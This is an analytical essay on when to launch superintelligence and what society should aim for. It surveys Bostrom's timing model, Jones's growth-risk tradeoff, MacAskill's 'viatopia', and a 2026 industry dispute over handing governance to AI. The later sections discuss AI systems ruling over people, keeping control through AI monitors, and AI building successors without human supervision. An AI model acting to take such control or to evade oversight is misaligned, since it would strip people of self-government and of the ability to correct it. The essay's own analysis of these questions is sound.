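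Binder's condition gives no value to life before the launch. This hardly matters if success brings 1,400 years, because Bostrom's formula, which does count life before the launch, also gives a wait of about three years. But if success brings only 60 years, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of more than eight. If safety work achieves nothing, Binder's condition would also justify launching immediately given any background risk, even if the launch had a 99 per cent chance of causing extinction. Yet at a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would survive another thousand years on average, and few people would exchange those for a 1 per cent chance of something better.

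Bostrom himself once made the best-known case for putting humanity's survival first. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that people could eventually settle other galaxies, so any delay would prevent an enormous number of lives. But he thought reducing the risk of extinction mattered far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the opportunity lasts for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses about 1 per cent of it, so reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point could justify waiting that long.

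Bostrom hasn't necessarily changed his mind, since the 2003 and 2026 papers are about different people. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he had already recognised in his 2014 book that concern for people now alive favours speed.

### Growth and the value of life

In a 2024 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones asks a related question: how long should people use AI to drive growth if it keeps making them richer but each year of use carries the same risk of extinction?

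Suppose each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and consumption stays level once people stop using it. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year. If a year of life is initially worth six times annual consumption to them, when they should stop depends on how quickly extra wealth stops making them happier.

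With a logarithmic utility function, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of happiness. People should then keep going until they are about 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a total risk of 33 per cent. If the benefit of extra consumption falls faster, in proportion to 1/*c*² instead of 1/*c* for consumption *c*, they should stop after about four and a half years. By then they would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a total risk of about 4 per cent.

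These two functions differ only in how much a rich person gains from getting richer, yet under one it is worth gambling for nearly nine times as long as under the other. As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. A rich person may gain little from a second house but a great deal from another healthy decade. The case for taking a large risk is therefore much stronger if AI can cure ageing than if it mostly makes people richer.

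### Future people

Critics in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper objected most strongly to its leaving out future generations. One argued that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he was not endorsing the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it worth working out which choice it supports. He suggested that the view might be one member of a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which different moral theories share influence over a decision.

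Other readers thought most people do put the living first. One cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. A critic replied that governments plan nuclear waste storage for centuries ahead. Both could be right, since people can care less about distant descendants than about their parents and still care whether they have descendants at all.

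Even a little concern for future people can justify a longer wait. One reader reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that people who cared only about themselves would wait about 9 years and launch at a risk of 32 per cent. With that sacrifice, they could wait about 22 years and launch at 16 per cent.

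Philosophers have also long disputed whether only existing people should count. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* discusses a problem that Derek Parfit described in 1984. Our choices affect which people are born as well as how well they live. If an action is wrong only when it makes a particular person worse off, it seems permissible to create someone whose life is barely worth living instead of a different person with a wonderful one. A growing number of philosophers accept that conclusion, and others have revised the view to avoid it, so the problem doesn't decisively refute the view. But the problem shows that it can have surprising consequences even when there is no risk of extinction.

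Another objection applies Bostrom's arithmetic to a different case. Suppose a superintelligence could give 3 per cent of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97 per cent, chosen at random. Each person's life expectancy would be the same as if everyone faced a 97 per cent risk of extinction together. Nearly everyone would call the killing an atrocity, but the shared risk is worse in one way, because extinction would leave nobody to have children.

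Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the expected results are equal, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, and a calculation of average life expectancy leaves them out.

### Who gets to decide

Bostrom's comparison with surgery raises the question of who has agreed to the operation, and Häggström complains that the paper never mentions consent. He suspects that if you asked ordinary people how much risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would think you were crazy. Häggström calls it paternalism to answer that they are confused about what they really want, and he doesn't support paternalism that might kill everyone.

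When a reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that in the surgery example the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the options can help whoever decides. He also expected that the actual decision process would not be fully legitimate, so it was useful to know which way to push. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the analogy still fails because a patient can refuse surgery, whereas even people who voted against a launch that might kill everyone could not opt out of it.

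Societies impose some risks without asking each person, such as when airliners fly over houses whose owners never agreed to it. But those risks are tiny, and the people on the ground can benefit from air travel too. A one-in-ten chance of killing everyone needs a stronger justification.

Asking for consent might also change how long the world waits. The median person is a little over 30 and has well under a 1 per cent chance of dying this year. If people voted purely to maximise their own life expectancy, most would choose to keep waiting even after launching had become attractive to the old and the ill. Children, who wouldn't have a vote, have even more to lose from launching too early.

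### What else people want

People care about more than living longer. The first critic in the forum listed other things they want, including happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children is a reason to wait, but concern for one's parents is a reason to hurry, and that AI could explain the world to people who already find it baffling. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis, which isn't in the paper.

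The first reply is weaker than it looks. A grandmother may want her grandchildren to inherit a world more than she wants to live another 1,400 years, and a sum of life-years leaves out that wish. People who think immortality would be bad for them have an even simpler reason to reject the trade.

The calculation also treats death as the worst possible result. Some readers feared that a few powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for ones are good. In the simplest calculation, that lowers the highest extinction risk worth taking from 97 to 77 per cent. Small chances of very bad lives therefore matter more than Bostrom's tables suggest.

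Others asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer, since ordinary medical research might slow ageing and frozen bodies might be preserved until medicine could revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for freezing. In his paper he calculates the effect of a fall in death rates before launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. A reader who expects a major treatment for ageing within 20 years should therefore favour a longer wait than the waits in his main tables.

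### Whether waiting makes AI safer

All these calculations assume a rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. Raising the assumed rate from 1 to 10 per cent a year can change the best choice from launching today to waiting nine years. The rate also depends on what people do with the time. A pause might achieve very little if safety researchers lose their funding or have no advanced systems to study.

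OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 is some evidence for Bostrom's view that working on the real system helps, since the company quickly fixed the flaws its agents had found. It is weaker evidence about whether researchers can give an AI the right aims, which may be the harder problem.

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could accept much of Bostrom's model and still want a long delay. With a 99 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait in his table is more than 35 years. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to manage it safely. If that worked, safety progress might be slow for decades and then accelerate, which none of his scenarios covers.

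The risk might also rise during the wait. Bostrom assumes that safety work makes a launch steadily less dangerous, but companies that postpone a launch may keep making the system more capable. Suppose that each year safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk, while greater capability multiplies the remaining risk by 1.15. A 20 per cent risk would grow to almost 24 per cent after five years. In that case, launching now would be better than delaying only the launch, but it would be better still to stop making the system more capable while safety work continued.

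## Does a safe transition need an agreed destination?

People who agree to wait for safer AI may still disagree about what they are waiting for. Someone who wants superintelligence to cure ageing will use the time differently from someone who wants the world to stay recognisable. MacAskill thinks people can prepare without settling such disagreements, as long as they aim for a good intermediate stage, which he calls viatopia (roughly, "by way of this place"). In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he compares humanity to hikers lost in the wilderness who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

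MacAskill rejects the more obvious approach of working out what a perfect society would look like and building it. Since Plato's *Republic*, people have confidently designed ideal societies that their descendants found appalling. He expects any utopia designed today to look just as bad to later generations.

MacAskill also rejects solving the most urgent problem, then the next, with no larger aim, an approach the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". He thinks it has considerable merit in ordinary times, but in a fast transition many huge problems would arrive together, and solving one could make another worse. For example, governments might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down while they get better at cooperating. Someone who deals only with urgent problems will tend to choose the cures, because patients are dying now. This approach also relies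 on people noticing and correcting their mistakes, which fast change gives them less time to do.

### What would count as viatopia

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill proposes a similar list for whole societies, which he calls provisional. It includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. A society also needs to be able to choose its direction, so he adds conditions such as keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and organising public debate so that better arguments win over time. These arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

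MacAskill also formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half the value of the best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

The definition and the list can conflict. Suppose one society has a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible outcome and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction counts as zero, its expected value is 60 per cent of the best, so it meets the definition, even though the list includes a very low risk of catastrophe. A second society that is perfectly safe but will never achieve more than 40 per cent of the best does not meet the definition. For people who doubt that value can be measured this way, MacAskill offers a different test, in which a near-best outcome must be very likely and a terrible one very unlikely. The first society would fail that test. The list is the more useful guide,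 since nobody could calculate the expected values the definition requires.

### How much survival is worth

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill worries about the safe but limited society. The series of essays argues that survival alone may secure only a little of the value available. To use invented figures, if humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving world would on average be 20 per cent as good as it could be, the expected value is 18 per cent of the maximum. Removing every risk of extinction would raise it to 20 per cent, while making the surviving world as good as possible would raise it to 90 per cent.

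A rich and peaceful world could still fall far short of its potential because of one moral mistake. For example, if most minds were eventually digital and could suffer, a law treating them all as property might do enough harm to outweigh everything good in that world. The people who benefited from the law might see nothing wrong with it.

The argument depends on comparing the future with the best possible one. Most people would consider a world without poverty, disease or war a triumph, and there is no agreed scale on which it scores only 20 per cent. But someone who rejects such a scale can still accept that a society should be able to discover and correct its moral mistakes.

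In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that one way to keep that possible is for major new laws and institutions to lapse unless people renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with an interim agreement, started negotiating a permanent one after five years, and brought that into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

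MacAskill thinks expiry dates would suit decisions that nobody yet knows how to make well, such as what rights AI systems should have. The time limit could depend on the amount of computation done instead of the number of years passed, so that it would arrive sooner if AI sped everything up. But an expiry date does little good if the people in power can renew their own authority. MacAskill warns that his suggestions are not deeply vetted and that many may prove misguided or harmful.

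### Deliberating first

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord recommends reaching existential security first and then taking as long as necessary to work out what a good future would be. He and MacAskill have promoted this "long reflection". MacAskill now treats it as one possible form of viatopia, and thinks it might not take very long if superintelligence helped.

It makes sense to reach safety first and debate the destination afterward, because a society that isn't in danger has time for a long debate. But everyone has to avoid irreversible actions during that debate. If a company sent out probes to claim other solar systems in the third year of a fifty-year debate, it would settle part of the question by itself. Somebody would need the power to stop the company, and people would have to create that authority before they had finished debating who should have power.

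### Sharing the gains

Rivals might accept such restraint more readily if they expected to gain from it. In MacAskill's summary, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could create so much wealth that everyone could get vastly more of what they want by cooperating. He calls this outcome "Paretopia". For most people, making sure that this wealth is created, and that they get some of it, would then matter much more than increasing their share.

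Suppose two rival countries each have an income of 1, AI could raise their combined income to 1,000, and each country values every doubling of its income equally. An equal share of 500 would be about nine doublings, and the full 1,000 would be about ten. Even a country certain to beat its rival should therefore prefer sharing if the contest carried more than about a 10 per cent risk of leaving it no richer than it is now.

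The argument works less well for goals without diminishing returns. A government that valued each extra share of resources equally would be indifferent between a guaranteed 80 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of everything. Some governments also want to be the one power that nobody can threaten, and two countries can't both achieve that, even if both become 500 times richer. The early power-sharing agreements that MacAskill favours would still depend on the winner keeping its word.

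### Directions instead of a destination

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn avoid choosing an end state by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those priorities are. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction to move in from each starting point. For example, a libertarian who cares little about economic equality and a socialist who cares a great deal might both have reason to care somewhat more if AI made it very cheap to help the poor.

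They group their policy aims under four headings. Efficiency means making the total benefits as large as possible and not wasting or destroying them. Allocation covers who gets them. Population covers the creation and treatment of new minds, including digital ones, and process covers how people make decisions.

These aims can conflict even under one heading. Efficiency, for example, includes both reaching humanity's full potential eventually and getting there soon enough for people alive today to benefit. Bostrom and his co-authors leave the balance to each person's values, and Bostrom's later work on timing shows how much that balance matters.

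Their approach also conflicts with MacAskill's over concentrated power. They suggest that preventing a catastrophic failure of cooperation could involve favouring a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world. MacAskill sees such dominance as one of the main things to prevent, because he fears that a company or country controlling superintelligence could turn into something like a world government. He thinks even a democracy might become autocratic once it no longer needed its citizens' labour. The two approaches conflict on this even though both are meant to appeal to people with different values.

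### The case against a common goal

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic defence of solving problems one at a time in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought people could agree on the worst evils much more easily than on an ideal society. Remaking a whole society to a plan requires a few people to have great power, and they will be tempted to silence anyone who complains. Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", in which reforms are small enough for people to see what went wrong and fix it.

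Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge leads to a similar conclusion. If a central office cannot find out what people need today, it is even less likely to know what their grandchildren will want. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he compared people who agree to central planning without agreeing on its purpose to travellers who commit to a journey together before deciding where to go. The travellers may all end up on a trip that most of them didn't want.

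Viatopia partly avoids these objections because it doesn't require anyone to describe the final society. But people would still have to work together without choosing a destination, which is what Hayek warned about. MacAskill can answer that the conditions he proposes are useful whatever society people later choose. This is convincing for avoiding extinction, but less so for some of his other conditions. A religious community that believes it already knows how to live may not want its children encouraged to rethink their values. Someone also has to design the debates in which better arguments are supposed to win, and the designers could easily favour arguments like their own.

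Making the arrangements hard to overturn creates a similar problem, because it protects them from a would-be dictator but also from a later majority with good reasons to change them. Expiry dates would make it easier for that majority to revise the arrangements, but would also make it easier for a dictator to get rid of them.

The philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", which MacAskill counts as a possible viatopia, is the version that best respects differences. In it, many communities live by their own ideals, people can leave whenever they like, and no community can impose its way of life on another. Even this needs an authority to protect people's freedom to leave and to stop a community from building something that could kill its neighbours, so Popper's worry about the people in charge still applies.

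Popper and MacAskill may differ less in practice than they seem to. A piecemeal reformer who ranked evils by how hard they are to reverse would put extinction and permanent dictatorship at the top, and so reach most of MacAskill's advice without any vision of a good society. MacAskill's list includes both abundance and a low risk of catastrophe, but doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. Viatopia alone therefore wouldn't settle whether a government should hurry towards medical cures.

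### The dispute over handing power to AI

In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry began arguing publicly about one destination, a world in which AI systems make the most important decisions. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had largely accepted this future because people saw it as inevitable rather than good. He called this a "silent consensus", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

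Ball himself rejects that future. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views and not the company's, he describes competition pushing people out of economic decisions, much as Kulveit and colleagues do. But he adds that people might still live well if the machines cared about them. Ball thinks the technology industry has imagined plenty of future inventions but has no positive vision of future institutions.

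Few people defend handing control to AI under their own names. One exception is the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in a 2023 talk that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this without fear. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule over everyone. He told her that he would prefer a different outcome, but that superintelligence could no longer be stopped and he saw no other option. His greatest fear was that everyone might die.

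A pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, offers some support for the claim that a handover is hard to avoid. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations have done best for decades by committing themselves to the coming of advanced AI. He says they end up devoting more of themselves to it, whatever their original purpose. This explains why firms feel pressure to delegate, but it doesn't show that governments couldn't limit all of them together.

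Mowshowitz agrees that a handover would be bad, but thinks every other plan for living with superintelligence would either be worse or soon fail. The only alternative he accepts is not to build it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI thinks people could stay in charge by using well-behaved AI to monitor and contain the rest. According to Mowshowitz, Barak admits that this won't work on the present path and would need a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to impose.

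Leaders of Anthropic's rivals have spoken more firmly. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He said it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He thinks a future that gives everyone more power is possible if the whole industry changes course. The long excerpts in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* don't explain how people would keep control after that change, which is the hard part. Altman said earlier that month that a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch".

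Three days after Wang's post, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei believed people would and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic disputed it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Axios also described an Anthropic slide from several years ago about a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). The slide's age makes it weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe now.

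Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, but people should not give up self-government even if that promise is true. This argument, he wrote, "applies word for word against governance by AI".

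He distinguished governing from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks automating tasks can save many lives, but that governments or companies may need to limit it where it destroys jobs too quickly. Anthropic also does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision. He accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

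Some of his earlier remarks sound different. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in late 2024 he predicted AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around. In February 2026 he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. The first remark is a prediction, and he could have made it while disliking the result. The second fits his distinction if he meant something like surgery, but would be harder to reconcile with it if he meant national defence.

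Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would first ask whether to build such powerful AI at all. Amodei has called for elected governments to oversee the technology jointly, but his company is already building it. He has also said that he would not yet give representative governments a role in writing Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its values, because legislation is too slow. The criticism is fair on this point, since influencing how an AI behaves gives people much less say than deciding whether it should exist.

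Defending human control can also concentrate power. According to *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, The Harvard Salient's critical account of a lecture by Ball, he suggested restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. Most people might then have no more say than under an AI government.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance is sensible, but it gets harder to apply as the tasks get larger. Scheduling hospital appointments is a task, while deciding which patients a health service can afford to treat is governance, even if a minister signs the decision. Yet an AI that schedules appointments well is an obvious candidate for deciding who gets treated. One practical check is whether people could take the work back. A city that let AI run its traffic lights could probably return to the old system within weeks. A finance ministry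 that had let AI write every budget for twenty years might have nobody left who could do it, and parliament would then have very little choice about renewing the arrangement, even if the law required it to vote.
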